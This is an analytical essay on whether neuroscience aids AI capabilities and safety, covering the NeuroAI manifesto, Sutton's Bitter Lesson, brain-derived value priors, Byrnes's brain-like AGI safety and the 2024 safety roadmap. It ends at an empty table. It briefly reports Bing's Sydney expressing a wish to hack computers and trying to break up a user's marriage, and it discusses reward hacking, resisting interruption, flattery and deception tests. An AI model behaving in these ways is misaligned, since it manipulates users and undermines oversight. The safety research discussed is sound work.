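Gershman's inference about 1981 is a little quick, because experiments that don't supply an algorithm may still keep two researchers on the right problem for ten years. He also defines neuroscience more narrowly than his opponents do. In Brain Inspired's *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman* (2021), a podcast debate, he said he was sceptical about what engineers could learn from "actual biology", as distinct from psychology, whereas Hassabis and colleagues had counted psychology as part of neuroscience. Reinforcement learning is therefore a success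 for neuroscience under their definition but mostly a success for psychology under his. The difference matters for funding, because the history of conditioning supports behavioural studies of animal learning, while the manifesto calls for research on neural circuits.

Gershman doesn't discuss attention, the manifesto's most recent example. In a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, each word's representation is updated with a weighted average of information from other words:

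outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from word j, and aᵢⱼ is the weight that the network gives it when processing word i. This resembles human attention in that some inputs count for more than others. Zador and colleagues claim only that brains "loosely inspired" the method, a phrase Gershman also uses. It is their most recent example of the brain's influence, but when they discuss energy use, they criticise language models for relying on this architecture and ignoring the feedback loops that brains use.

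Still, two cases can't show which way ideas mostly flowed. Gershman leaves out experience replay and elastic weight consolidation, which Hassabis and colleagues say drew more specifically on neuroscience. He also lists theories that neuroscientists borrowed, such as information theory and Fourier analysis, but those came from engineering and mathematics, not AI.

*The Bidirectionality of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a chapter in the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, offers better evidence that AI has influenced neuroscience. James DiCarlo, another signatory of the manifesto, said at the workshop that decades of anatomy had mapped the connections between visual areas without explaining how they process an image. Around 2013, his group used AI tools to tune models until they could recognise objects, which led to what he considers the best current hypotheses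 about that part of the brain. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, finds that the two fields are still growing together, but he measures the spread of AI within neuroscience, so his result is compatible with Gershman's.

### Reading principles off a brain

Gershman also makes an argument about the future that doesn't depend on who influenced whom. AI researchers usually say they want principles from the brain and can do without the anatomical detail, but nobody can see a principle directly in a recording. A neuroscientist needs a theory to decide what kind of structure to look for. Better statistical methods don't remove that need, because someone still has to interpret their output.

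In the podcast he put this as a dilemma. A laboratory that collects data without a theory won't know what it has found. He compared it to someone who has never heard of computation, finds a computer on the pavement and tries to understand it by handling it. But if the laboratory already has a computational theory, engineers can program it and see if it works without looking at a brain.

His opponent was Christopher Summerfield, who worked at Oxford and DeepMind and co-wrote the 2017 review. Summerfield said he didn't disagree at all. He thought neuroscience's main contribution to AI was its methods, especially designing experiments that show how a system solves a problem, whereas machine learning researchers tend to ask only whether it does. That is a reasonable defence of neuroscientists, but it is much more modest than the hope in the manifesto that studying neural circuits will reveal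 the ingredients of intelligence.

The dilemma also leaves out the cases between having no theory and having the right one. Researchers often have several half-formed theories, and brain data can help them choose. Gershman accepts this. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, he regards that as a good clue that the engineers are on the right track, at least if they want human-like intelligence. Hassabis and colleagues called this validation, one of the two uses of neuroscience they proposed in 2017. The two sides agree on that use but disagree about whether neuroscience can be a source of new mechanisms.

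Such agreement between brains and machines is weaker evidence than it looks, though. By Gershman's own argument, if neuroscientists get most of their theories from AI, they will mostly test the brain for algorithms that AI researchers already use. They may then find the popular ones only because nobody looked for anything else.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, made the best-known case for scale in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but it complicates the system, and progress then stalls while the simpler method keeps improving with each new generation of computers.

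His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Most computer-chess researchers in the 1990s were trying to capture how people understand the game, and were dismayed when a program built on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. In speech recognition, researchers who used their knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to researchers who used statistics. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply posted the following week, Brooks observed that this argument suited many newcomers to AI, who preferred large networks and massive computing power to specialised designs.

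Sutton warns against building in "how we think we think", meaning researchers' ideas about objects, space or chess openings. He doesn't mention neuroscience, and he doesn't object to building in the methods by which a machine learns such things for itself. He also notes that modern vision systems still use convolution. *The Bitter Lesson* is therefore not an argument against a learning rule that comes from a brain, as long as the rule keeps improving as computers do. Experience replay meets that condition. So does Zador's proposal to search for compact wiring rules and then train the networks they produce, since search and learning are the two methods Sutton recommends.

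Copying particular circuits from a brain map is more doubtful. An engineer who copies a mouse's circuit for judging distance is building in a solution, and Sutton would expect a learned solution to eventually outperform it. But his historical evidence concerns people's beliefs about their own thinking, which are often wrong, whereas a map of real wiring would at least be a measurement.

Sutton is much less sure that *The Bitter Lesson* supports ever larger language models than many people who cite it for that purpose. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview on the website of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he calls such models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they made enormous use of computation but learned from human-written text, which is in finite supply. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He has a stake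 in this, since he and Javed, his former student, have founded a company to build such systems, and he says in the interview that he had been discussing investment with his hosts that day.

### A higher bar for funding

Ankit Patel applied *The Bitter Lesson* to neuroscience in *Neuroscience → AI* (2023), quoting it on a slide headed "The Bitter Lesson (adapted to NS)". Patel, who teaches neuroscience at Baylor College of Medicine and engineering at Rice University, presented the slides at the workshop where DiCarlo spoke. The title slide is dated March 2023, but the National Academies' *Workshop Agenda* (2024) lists the workshop in March 2024.

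Patel's "hard truth" is that engineering intelligence doesn't seem to require a deep understanding of it, only "more Data and more Compute". He objects to spending millions of dollars on brain experiments because they will supposedly advance AI, but not to trying ideas from neuroscience in software, which is cheap. He says he has seen "jaw-dropping claims" on grant panels, and wants reviewers to demand much more of those claims. He thinks researchers who study the brain to relieve disease should say so and leave AI out of it.

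Patel also draws on his time with MICrONS, a US intelligence research project that mapped part of a mouse's cortex and recorded its activity. He asks why he and his colleagues on the project couldn't make a bigger impact on AI. Zador and colleagues praise MICrONS as a pioneer, because its stated purpose was to produce new AI algorithms. Patel's disappointment is only one participant's view, and the data may yet prove useful, but the manifesto describes the data set without naming any algorithm that came from it.

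Patel exempts three kinds of work from his criticism. The first is building large models that predict how a brain area responds to many stimuli, which engineers might use to give vision systems a head start. The second is working out the mathematics of how very simple artificial networks learn. The third is building tools to audit AI, so that people can debug and certify a model.

His example of auditing is a program called the Audit Engine, which breaks a network's decision down into contributions from each example it was trained on. To test it, Patel removed the 20 per cent of the training data that the program rated most important and retrained the network. Accuracy fell from 84 to 73 per cent, compared with 82 per cent when he removed 20 per cent at random. This suggests the program finds the examples that matter, at least on a small task. However, Patel reported these results himself,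 and he exempts his own business from his criticism, since he is co-founder and chief executive of Audit AI, the company developing the program.

That test did not involve a brain. Patel takes from neuroscience the practice of disturbing a system and measuring what changes, much as Summerfield had suggested. Patel calls the wider field "artificial neuroscience" and wants it to develop tests for an AI system's values, its goals and any intent to deceive. This is a reason for AI companies to hire neuroscientists, but it does not justify recording from more neurons.

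He was a little more hopeful when the audience questioned him. According to the proceedings, he and Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, agreed that AI would benefit from a better understanding of humans' evolved inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that steer what a learner concludes from limited data. He added that AI researchers are intrigued by how brains learn from fewer examples than current models need. This is close to what Zador argued in 2019.

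### Birds and aeroplanes

Engineers often sum up the objection by saying that nobody studies birds to build better planes. Zador and colleagues reply that the history is wrong, since the pioneers of aviation did study birds and some engineers still do. They also say the comparison fails because the two fields have different aims. Airlines want speed, range and cargo capacity, on which planes passed birds long ago, whereas AI researchers want to match or exceed human intelligence. Aircraft designers would be wise to study birds if they wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch.

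The reply works for anyone who wants a machine to do what an animal does. But much of AI, like commercial aviation, has other goals. Summerfield, who was arguing for neuroscience, said he wouldn't expect it to help predict how proteins fold. Zador and colleagues also weaken their contrast by writing "achieve (or exceed)", since a company that wants to exceed human performance at writing software has little reason to care whether the program works as a person does.

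An engineer building a machine to land on a branch could film birds to see what the machine has to achieve, without studying their brains. Javed uses an almost identical example in the Sequoia interview, a drone that navigates by echolocation like a bat. He would let the drone fly and learn from its own mistakes rather than study bats. The manifesto's reply therefore shows that animals make good targets for some machines, but it takes a further argument to show that engineers need to know how an animal's brain does the job.

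### Reasoning, robots and energy since 2023

In early 2023, Zador and colleagues based their case for neuroscience in AI partly on language models' weak reasoning about the physical world, and partly on a bet that matching animals' abilities was most of the work of building general AI. They also wrote that a growing number of AI researchers doubted that scaling up would be enough.

These claims have weakened a good deal for reasoning. By the summer of 2025, language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result mentioned in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), and their makers had not needed to build an artificial mouse first. Scale alone does not explain this progress, because companies now add reinforcement learning to models that have already learned from text, and that method has roots in animal psychology. But those roots are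 decades old, so they fit Gershman's account at least as well as the manifesto's.

Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case. He said that working out what follows from given assumptions is like planning, but that a machine can learn how the physical world behaves only by acting in it. He has a point, and an olympiad medal doesn't prove that a machine has physical common sense, but it is good evidence that a machine can learn to reason at a high level without a body.

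The manifesto's claims about bodies have held up better. Sutton and Dwarkesh Patel disagreed about most things, but they agreed that AI systems could solve hard mathematical problems and still lack the ability of all mammals to keep learning throughout life. A language model's weights stay fixed after release. Sutton even shares the manifesto's emphasis on animals. He said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and he called language a thin layer on top. Zanichelli and colleagues found in September 2025 that nobody had yet reproduced even a worm's full range of behaviour.

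A robot doesn't have to resemble an animal to do useful work. Sonya Huang, one of Sutton's interviewers at Sequoia, said that many of the newest self-driving car companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation and then adjusted them for real roads. If so, engineers taught a machine to move through an unpredictable world without modelling an animal's brain. Javed objected that a large team of engineers has to keep correcting such a simulation whenever the real world turns out to be different. His objection applies equally to the manifesto's plan to train artificial animals in a physics simulator and move to physical robots later.

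Brittleness was still a problem for both image classifiers and the best Go program when Mineault and colleagues reviewed it in 2024. So the manifesto was largely right about which problems outside reasoning would persist. Its claim that neuroscience is the way to fix them has much less support. Sutton and Javed, for instance, want to solve lifelong learning with their own modified version of the standard training method.

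The manifesto's point about energy has held up best, and the critics largely accept it. Gershman thinks biology can help engineers reduce energy use. He notes that chips which communicate in spikes, as neurons do, already need far less power, although it isn't clear which biological details are responsible. Sutton and Javed are aiming for a system with a trillion adjustable numbers that runs on 20 watts, the power of a human brain. When Harvard set up the Kempner Institute to study natural and artificial intelligence, Gershman told its directors that if they really wanted biologically inspired AI, they should limit its computers to the wattage of a light bulb, but they didn't take his advice. Such a limit would have been a fair test of the manifesto, because it would have shown whether ideas from the brain could do better than ordinary engineering when neither could rely on more computing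 power.

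## Safety arguments from the brain before the roadmap

Researchers were arguing that brain science could make AI safer at least eight years before Mineault and colleagues posted their roadmap. Some thought engineers might one day build AI that works like a brain, and that somebody should prepare for it. Others thought knowledge of the brain could make AI safer no matter how engineers built it. The early writers often moved between these two arguments without comment.

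### Mammalian values

In *Mammalian Value Systems* (July 2016), Gopal Sarma, of Emory University's medical school, and Nick Hay, of the AI company Vicarious, suggested a starting point for machines that have to learn what people want. The paper begins with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a machine won't acquire decent goals just by becoming more intelligent. Sarma and Hay give the example of a household robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious, doesn't know that the family loves it, and serves it for dinner.

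Nobody can write down everything a family cares about, so some alignment researchers want the machine to infer it by watching people. They call this inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it, while the inverse version starts with behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. In its Bayesian form, the machine computes

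P(v | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | v) × P(v)

Here v is one candidate set of values, and the prior, P(v), is the probability the machine assigns to v before it observes anyone's behavior. Sarma and Hay want neuroscience to supply a better prior.

If the robot starts with 1,024 equally plausible candidates and each observation rules out half of them, it needs ten observations to find the right one. If it starts with eight, it needs only three. Because the robot cooks while it learns, needing fewer observations gives it fewer chances to make a terrible dinner.

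To build the prior, Sarma and Hay divide human values into those all mammals share, those human cognition adds, and those added by several millennia of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, they borrow a list of seven emotional systems from Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who worked in affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotions. The seven are seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Most depend on circuits deep below the cortex. Care, for instance, involves part of the hypothalamus and the hormone oxytocin. The list would give a machine a starting assumption that people bond, grieve and protect their young. The machine could learn the rest, including customs such as table manners, from books, films and the internet.

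Cultures seem to disagree about values, which is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to learn "human" ones. Sarma and Hay respond with the example of two friends choosing a restaurant. One asks for Indian food because she likes spice, the other asks for Italian because he likes noodles, and a Thai restaurant suits them both. They suggest that many conflicts between cultures may be like this, and that a more intelligent system would find the solution. That seems too hopeful, because shared values can also cause conflict, as when two dogs fight over a bone they both want.

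It is also unclear whether the machine is supposed to use the list to understand people or to have the seven drives itself. Sarma and Hay mostly write about a starting guess that the machine refines, but they also imagine an AI built "around a core mammalian goal structure", which includes rage. It is useful for a robot to recognize when its owner is furious, but not to become furious itself. When Mineault and colleagues took up the idea in 2024, they suggested working out the human reward functions, building in the relevant ones, and leaving out aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy. They added that the right values for an AI might differ from human values.

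### Checking the science first

A prior can also make things worse. If the robot's eight candidates don't include the true values, it will never find them, because a candidate that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Anyone who builds a prior from neuroscience therefore needs the neuroscience to be right.

By 2017, large replication projects had found that many published results, in psychology and other fields, didn't hold up when other laboratories repeated the experiments. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), Sarma, Hay and Safron proposed a similar project for research on human values. Scientists would nominate "linchpin" findings, those that a lot of other work depends on, debate the list until they agreed, and repeat the experiments before anyone used the results to design AI.

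Sarma and colleagues acknowledged a dispute that threatened their starting point. Panksepp thought emotions come from programs that evolution has conserved across species. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people largely construct their emotions through social inference, and that the older animal research may rest on questionable interpretations. If she is right, a list of seven shared systems is a poor guide to what people value. Repeating experiments might not settle the dispute, since both camps can accept a result and disagree about what it means, so Sarma and colleagues wanted workshops and special issues of journals as well.

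A year later they had opened an online project to collect nominations, and they still described replication as the most immediate next step.

### Safety tests for a simulated worm

Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, proposed a second line of work, which was to build realistic simulations of the roundworm *C. elegans*, the fruit fly (about 100,000 neurons) and the zebrafish (about 10 million), each with a body in a virtual world. They pointed to OpenWorm, an international project in which the activity of simulated neurons drives the muscles of a simulated worm. AI researchers could take one of these simulated animals, remove biological details they didn't need, and experiment with the design.

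Four years later, the NeuroAI manifesto started its ladder of artificial animals with the same three kinds, for similar reasons. Sarma and colleagues observed that a fruit fly navigates as well as the best self-driving cars while using a tiny fraction of the power. They also thought people might need few examples to learn a concept because they have bodies and tie concepts to what they sense and do.

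Unlike the manifesto, their plan included safety tests. Alignment researchers had started to build small simulated worlds in which a program has to reach a goal without causing side effects, gaming its reward or resisting interruption. Sarma and colleagues proposed adapting these tests to virtual animals. They treated addiction as the animal version of reward hacking. They asked whether some species are more prone to it than others, and whether an engineer could make a simulated brain less prone to it by adding a module. The comparison is reasonable, because an addictive drug acts on the reward system without the animal doing anything the reward evolved to encourage. But they reported no such experiment, and they called their paper "largely descriptive".

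Sarma and colleagues also argued that safety work should run alongside the simulations from the start. Biologists would keep building the simulations to understand nervous systems and test treatments for disease, whether or not anyone cared about AI. If the simulations happened to lead to powerful AI, that route could advance a long way with biology funding while safety researchers focused on other approaches.

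Few people acted on any of this. Sarma and colleagues wrote that the safety community had paid little attention to this path. Some safety researchers knew about the work, since Owain Evans is thanked in all three papers, but discussing a draft takes little commitment. Mineault and colleagues summarised the mammalian proposal in a short passage of their roadmap and said that understanding its three components "may help". That is some recognition, but after eight years one would hope for an experiment. The simulated animals weren't ready either, and even the worm was still incomplete in 2025.

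### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, made a much fuller case in 2022 in his 15-post series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can learn and do the range of intellectual work that people can. Byrnes supposes that engineers someday build an AGI that learns and thinks by the same principles as the human brain, and he argues that how to use it safely is an unsolved technical problem.

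Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part "learns from scratch". *Two subsystems*, the third post, applies that phrase to any learning algorithm that starts with random settings, such as an untrained image classifier, and to any memory that starts out empty, however elaborate the design. He thinks more than 90 per cent of the brain learns from scratch, including the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum, and he calls this the Learning Subsystem. The rest, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which supplies the innate drives and reflexes, such as hunger and pain, that evolution had to specify in advance.

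This is partly compatible with Zador's view that animals are born with much of their ability, because a short genome could specify a few drives and a general layout for the learning part without listing its connections. The two still differ on how much the inborn wiring contributes. Byrnes also disagrees with Panksepp and Biven about where the innate part is, which matters to anyone hoping to copy the innate drives. They assign areas of the amygdala to rage and fear, two of their basic mammalian systems, while Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the brain that learns.

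In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, Byrnes wrote that the parts of a brain-like AGI that matter for safety would resemble "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning with a multi-dimensional value function". "Model-based" means that the system can predict what an action would lead to. The actor proposes actions, and the critic estimates how good the results would be. The value function has many dimensions because the critic makes several predictions instead of one. In a simple version, each prediction, whether of food, pain or company, has its own temporal-difference error.

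When a child decides whether to walk to a friend's house, the learning part of her brain predicts a snack, cold feet and some fun. The steering part determines how much each of these counts, so the snack counts for more if she's hungry. If she goes, what happens there corrects the predictions. If someone replaced the steering signals and left the learning machinery alone, she would grow up wanting quite different things.

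Whoever builds a brain-like AGI will have to give it a steering part of some kind, because the learning part needs a goal. They can't copy the human one, because nobody knows in enough detail how it produces compassion or guilt. For example, each person learns the concept of a friend in the cortex, presumably in a slightly different form. The hypothalamus doesn't contain that concept, yet evolution somehow made most people care about their friends. Byrnes wants safety researchers to find out how this works before anyone has a brain-like learning algorithm running.

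In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, he distinguishes two ways of using the answer. The makers of a "controlled AGI" would choose its drives so that it pursued the aims they set. A "social-instinct AGI" would have something like the human social drives. The second approach is attractive because humans show that it can work, at least sometimes. It can also fail, since many dictators, as far as anyone knows, had a normal hypothalamus.

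Byrnes accepts that safety work would be easier with a real AGI's code to test, but he thinks much of it can and must happen before one exists. One reason for urgency is that learning enough about the brain to build a brain-like AGI is, he says, "dramatically easier" than understanding the brain completely. Engineers can similarly know how to train an image classifier without knowing how the trained classifier recognises a dog. If he is right, the makers of the first brain-like AGI could understand its motives as poorly as engineers now understand a classifier's weights.

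The argument depends heavily on supposing that AGI will be brain-like. If AGI comes from language models instead, much of this work will have prepared for a machine that nobody built, though people might still learn something about human motives from it. Byrnes considers brain-like AGI a serious possibility, and he doesn't need it to be certain, because preparing for it is sensible if there is a fair chance of it and few others are doing the work.

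Neuroscientists have paid Byrnes some attention. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, adopts his division of the brain into learning and steering and calls it a "remarkable synthesis" of the literature. Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised cost functions into the brain to train different parts of the cortex.

### The preprint reaches LessWrong

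Zador and colleagues posted the NeuroAI preprint on 15 October 2022. The following week Cameron Berg, a recent graduate in cognitive science, presented it on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers read, and added a safety argument, which the preprint lacked. He reasoned that if AI still needed major breakthroughs, as Zador and colleagues said many leading researchers believed, then AGI was less likely to be an extension of existing methods. He concluded that safety researchers working on what they call prosaic AI, who assumed that it would be, should become less confident and take brain-based safety work "significantly more seriously".

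Berg had already written posts on brain-based alignment, so he was not neutral about the news. But he had arguments that didn't depend on the signatories' fame. Two were familiar from the case for capabilities: the brain is the only working example of general intelligence, and existing programs are brittle. He also thought studying what evolution had already found would be "orders of magnitude faster" than starting from scratch, much as adapting a trained network is faster than training a new one.

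The main reply came from a commenter whom another reader addressed as Paul, very probably the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He accepted that AGI might not be a clean extension of current systems, but disagreed that this was looking more likely. He argued that simple systems were improving with scale far more than almost all sceptics had expected, that insights from neuroscience were becoming less important relative to everything else, and that people were finding it harder to think of things models couldn't do. He added that DeepMind used to talk a lot about neuroscience but had been talking about it less, probably because it hadn't played a part in the company's major results.

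Berg answered that Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and the other signatories also knew the field, and they disagreed. Paul thought this missed the point. Most researchers had always believed that AI needed new ideas, and neuroscience had always been a popular place to look for them. He was claiming only that fewer people believed this than before, which 27 believers didn't contradict. He cited a survey in which about 17 per cent of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with language, thought scaling would solve practically any problem. He would have bet that the figure was below 5 per cent before 2018. In the same survey, 60 per cent still expected linguistics or cognitive science to inspire one of the top five results of 2030, which he guessed was a record low. He also noted that the preprint was an attempt to revive an approach that had fallen out of favour, so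 it was weak evidence that the approach was on the rise.

Berg then shifted his argument slightly. He pointed out that the signatories included Meta's chief AI scientist and DeepMind staff, who could steer the field where they wanted. He also extended the trend in a straight line from 5 per cent in 2018 and 17 per cent in 2022, which put the share of these researchers who would believe in scaling by 2035 at 56 per cent, and asked whether Paul really expected that. The arithmetic is correct, but one of the two points was Paul's guess, and 56 per cent isn't an absurd forecast anyway. Berg conceded that announcing an intention to build brain-like AI is different from building it, but he still thought brain-like AGI had become more probable than it was two weeks earlier.

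Other readers took a middle position. One, with a background in brain-inspired computing, agreed that deep learning was bad at saving energy and at handling loops and complex internal dynamics, but wasn't sure AGI needed any of these. This reader had thought feedback circuits were vital until transformers did similar tasks without them. They now expected deep learning to reach AGI first, even if a brain-like design would be far more efficient. Another reader thought that better brain scanning might make neuroscience more useful to AI within a decade, and that, with so much money in AI, people should expect neuroscientists to make more attempts at persuasion. Paul agreed that more detailed brain measurements might one day give a different kind of insight that was more directly useful for AI, though he didn't think scanning was the most likely source.

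Later events mostly support Paul's view of which methods would make progress, since language models learned to reason at a high level without new ideas from neuroscience. Berg was right to take brittleness seriously, because it persisted. But models improved so much despite it that it was weak evidence that the approach was near its limit.

Paul's claim about opinion is harder to judge, because a method's success doesn't show how many researchers think it is enough, and two of his comparisons with earlier years were guesses. Interest in NeuroAI has certainly not died. Harvard's Kempner Institute drew more than 1,000 people from 37 countries to a symposium on it, in person and online. That turnout fits what Berg hoped for, but it is also compatible with what Paul said, because a field can grow every year and still shrink as a share of AI research if the rest grows faster.

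### Preparing for a brain-like machine, or borrowing from the brain

The LessWrong exchange was about how likely brain-like AGI is. That matters a great deal for Byrnes's argument and much less for Sarma and Hay's. In rough terms:

value of preparing = P(AGI is brain-like) × benefit of being ready for it

value of borrowing = P(brain research yields something usable) × P(it works on the AI that people build) × benefit of using it

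One safety argument for neuroscience was that researchers should prepare for AI built like a brain. Another was that a good prior about human values would help any machine that learns by watching people, whether or not it has anything like a cortex. A language model winning an olympiad medal is a reason to think brain-like AI is less likely, which weakens the first argument but has little effect on the second. Sarma and colleagues used both in 2018, when they asked safety researchers to prepare for AI built from simulated animals and also offered a theory of human values for AI in general. Berg argued only for preparing, so his case was weaker the more progress came from scale.

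Borrowing from the brain has its own weak point, the transfer to other kinds of machine. Mineault and colleagues write that loss functions "can be transplanted directly and naturally to artificial systems", but deciding what a loss function should measure is harder than writing it into a training program. In young mammals, separation from a caregiver sets off the panic or grief system. A language model has no caregiver, no body, and no place to be separated from, so an engineer would have to decide what counts as separation before transplanting that system. Byrnes can largely avoid this difficulty because he assumes a machine enough like a brain for the drives to fit.

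## The 2024 roadmap: neuroscience as a route to safe AI

Most of the proposals that Mineault and colleagues evaluate would apply either findings about the brain or methods from neuroscience to AI safety. Sarma, Byrnes and a few others had already suggested doing this, often in blog posts, white papers and short talks. Mineault and colleagues wanted to work out in one place what these ideas would require. They planned a technical overview and ended up with about 100 pages. The Amaranth Foundation, which funds research on longevity and neuroscience, released the roadmap in November 2024.

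### Why people are the model

Humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and in some ways they are fairly safe. They cope with unfamiliar situations, usually explore without fatal mistakes, cooperate, and can tell what a speaker meant by an ambiguous sentence. A guest asked to clear the table, for example, doesn't throw away the plates. Mineault and colleagues attribute these traits to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, and think engineers could copy the mechanisms responsible.

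Hassabis and colleagues argued in 2017 that the brain proves general intelligence is possible. Mineault and colleagues argue that it also proves safe general intelligence is possible. They acknowledge that people also start wars, so they want to copy only selected mechanisms of the brain.

In *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay for neuroscientists in The Transmitter, Mineault explains why he thinks the work is urgent. In February 2023, Bing's chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told a New York Times columnist that it wanted to hack computers, declared its love for him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Sydney could do little harm because it could only talk, but an agent that controls a computer or a car could do much more. Some researchers, including Max Tegmark of MIT, want developers to concentrate on tools that don't act on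 their own. Mineault considers this a laudable precaution but expects companies to build agents anyway because automation is profitable.

He also admits that neuroscientists understand few of the relevant mechanisms. They can't yet explain why people resist adversarial examples, how they balance competing rewards, or how they simulate other minds well enough to cooperate. Engineers therefore have little to copy so far, although the premise is still a reason to do the research.

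### How they judged the proposals

Mineault and colleagues treat each proposal in roughly the same way. They state the idea, make it more specific if it was vague, and explain which safety problem it would help with. Then they ask which animal, part of the brain and kind of recording it would require, and how much data. Finally, they identify the missing research and make recommendations.

Mineault and colleagues also use Marr's three levels: the problem, the procedure and the physical parts. Inferring the brain's goals is mostly about the problem, copying how the visual system represents a picture is about the procedure, and simulating neurons one by one is about the parts. They want research at every level. Simulating all the parts is many years away and would waste a lot of computing power, but nobody knows which details make people robust, so researchers who ignored the parts could miss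 something essential.

That is a good reason to pursue several approaches, but it does little to help a funder decide which proposal to drop. In The Transmitter, Mineault calls the strategy "all-of-the-above".

### Copying the senses, the body and the wiring

A sensory digital twin is a network that predicts how an animal's neurons respond to what the animal sees or hears. Experimenters show a mouse thousands of photographs while recording from its visual cortex, then train the network to predict each neuron's response. The network has a core that turns the photograph into a set of features, and it predicts each neuron's response by weighting those features differently. Mineault and colleagues hope the core will capture whatever makes animal vision hard to fool, which would help with robustness. From ten earlier studies, they estimate that predicting 80 per cent of the explainable variation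 in responses to natural images takes about 8 hours of recording in the mouse's primary visual cortex and 3 in the macaque's. However, a network can predict neurons well without being robust, and in their simulations the gain over the best existing defence was small.

An embodied digital twin also simulates the animal's body and surroundings. Its builders would train a model to predict an animal's next moment of brain activity and movement from the previous ones, much as a language model predicts the next piece of a text. They would then connect the model to the simulated body. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to make a virtual rat copy the movements of real rats, and the activity inside the network resembled activity in the real rats' control circuits.

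No such model will match an animal second by second for long, because small errors grow, as they do in a weather forecast. Mineault and colleagues suggest checking short predictions against recordings and judging longer stretches by whether the overall pattern is right, as scientists judge climate models. They use the embodied Turing test for the longer stretches, in which a judge decides whether a virtual beaver behaves as beavers do. The virtual beaver doesn't have to match what a particular beaver did.

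The safety argument for these twins is about narrowing a search. Of all the systems that could behave intelligently, Mineault and colleagues expect only a small proportion to be safe for people. Matching brain activity, controlling a body or following a wiring diagram would rule out many candidates, and they hope that most of the safe ones would remain. In symbols:

P(safe | match) = P(match | safe) × P(safe) / P(match)

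Suppose one candidate in 100 is safe. If half of the safe candidates match the brain data but only one in 50 of the unsafe ones do, then about one in five matching candidates will be safe. If safe and unsafe candidates match equally often, the proportion stays at one in 100, however much data the researchers collect. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and Mineault and colleagues say the premise needs careful examination.

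Biophysically detailed models start from the brain's wiring instead. Researchers would map a brain's connections, estimate the electrical and chemical properties of its cells from samples, and simulate the whole brain. A faithful enough copy of a human brain should have roughly human values. Mineault and colleagues give two other arguments from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People have a lot of practice understanding one another, so they should find such a copy easier to understand than an unfamiliar kind of AI. Building it would also take enormous investment in scanners, so society should have advance warning. Mineault and colleagues see weaknesses in all three arguments (people may not understand a mind that runs much faster than theirs, for instance), but they point out that a copied brain only has to be safer than the alternatives.

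No one knows how much detail a safe copy of a person would need. One team simulated a whole fly brain with very simple neurons and reproduced the fly's feeding and grooming. Simulating one second of activity in a detailed model of 30,000 to 50,000 cortical neurons takes about 500 hours on a single processor core. If a copy needs that much detail, the approach is a long way off.

### Fine-tuning on brain data

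When people rate a chatbot's answers, the company learns which answer they preferred but not how they decided. Process supervision tries to teach a model the steps as well as the result. Mineault and colleagues think brain recordings could show some of the steps that people can't describe. A driver, for instance, may brake to avoid an accident before she could say what she saw. Recordings might also reveal when someone's behaviour doesn't match what they think. If an employee praises the boss's plan but privately thinks it is terrible, a model trained on the praise alone would learn to flatter.

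In one version of the method, volunteers look at pictures or listen to stories in a brain scanner. For every pair of items, researchers calculate how similar the brain's responses were, and then do the same for the model's internal activity. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on the combined loss

L = L_task + β · L_match

L_task measures errors on the ordinary task, L_match measures how far the two sets of similarities differ, and β sets how much L_match counts. If people's brains treat a husky as similar to a poodle, but the model puts it closer to a sledge because both appear in snow, L_match moves the model's representation of the husky back towards the dogs.

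Researchers have had some success with a cheaper version that uses people's judgements instead of brain recordings. One group asked people to compare pictures in sets of three, trained a "teacher" model on their answers, and used it to generate similar judgements for a much larger collection of pictures. Vision models fine-tuned on these judgements learned better from few examples and performed better on unfamiliar data. Moussa and colleagues instead fine-tuned three families of speech models on functional MRI recordings of blood flow in the brains of people listening to stories. The models got better at recognising speech and relied less on low-level features of the sound.

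None of this work has yet shown a safety benefit. In the closest attempt, researchers fine-tuned language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit. Mineault and colleagues suggest there may have been too little data, which is plausible, since they think useful recordings would need at least tens of hours per person and ideally hundreds. One project has scanned people watching six seasons of *Friends*, about 50 hours. For safety, Mineault and colleagues would prefer recordings of people playing games that involve cooperation, ethics or guessing what others think, such as Diplomacy and poker.

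They also ask when brain data would be worth the expense. It could be worth it if behaviour doesn't reveal the information at all, or if recordings deliver more information per dollar. For the second case they compare rates of information, using one estimate that a wide range of human behaviour conveys no more than 10 bits a second:

| Source | Bits per second |
|---|---|
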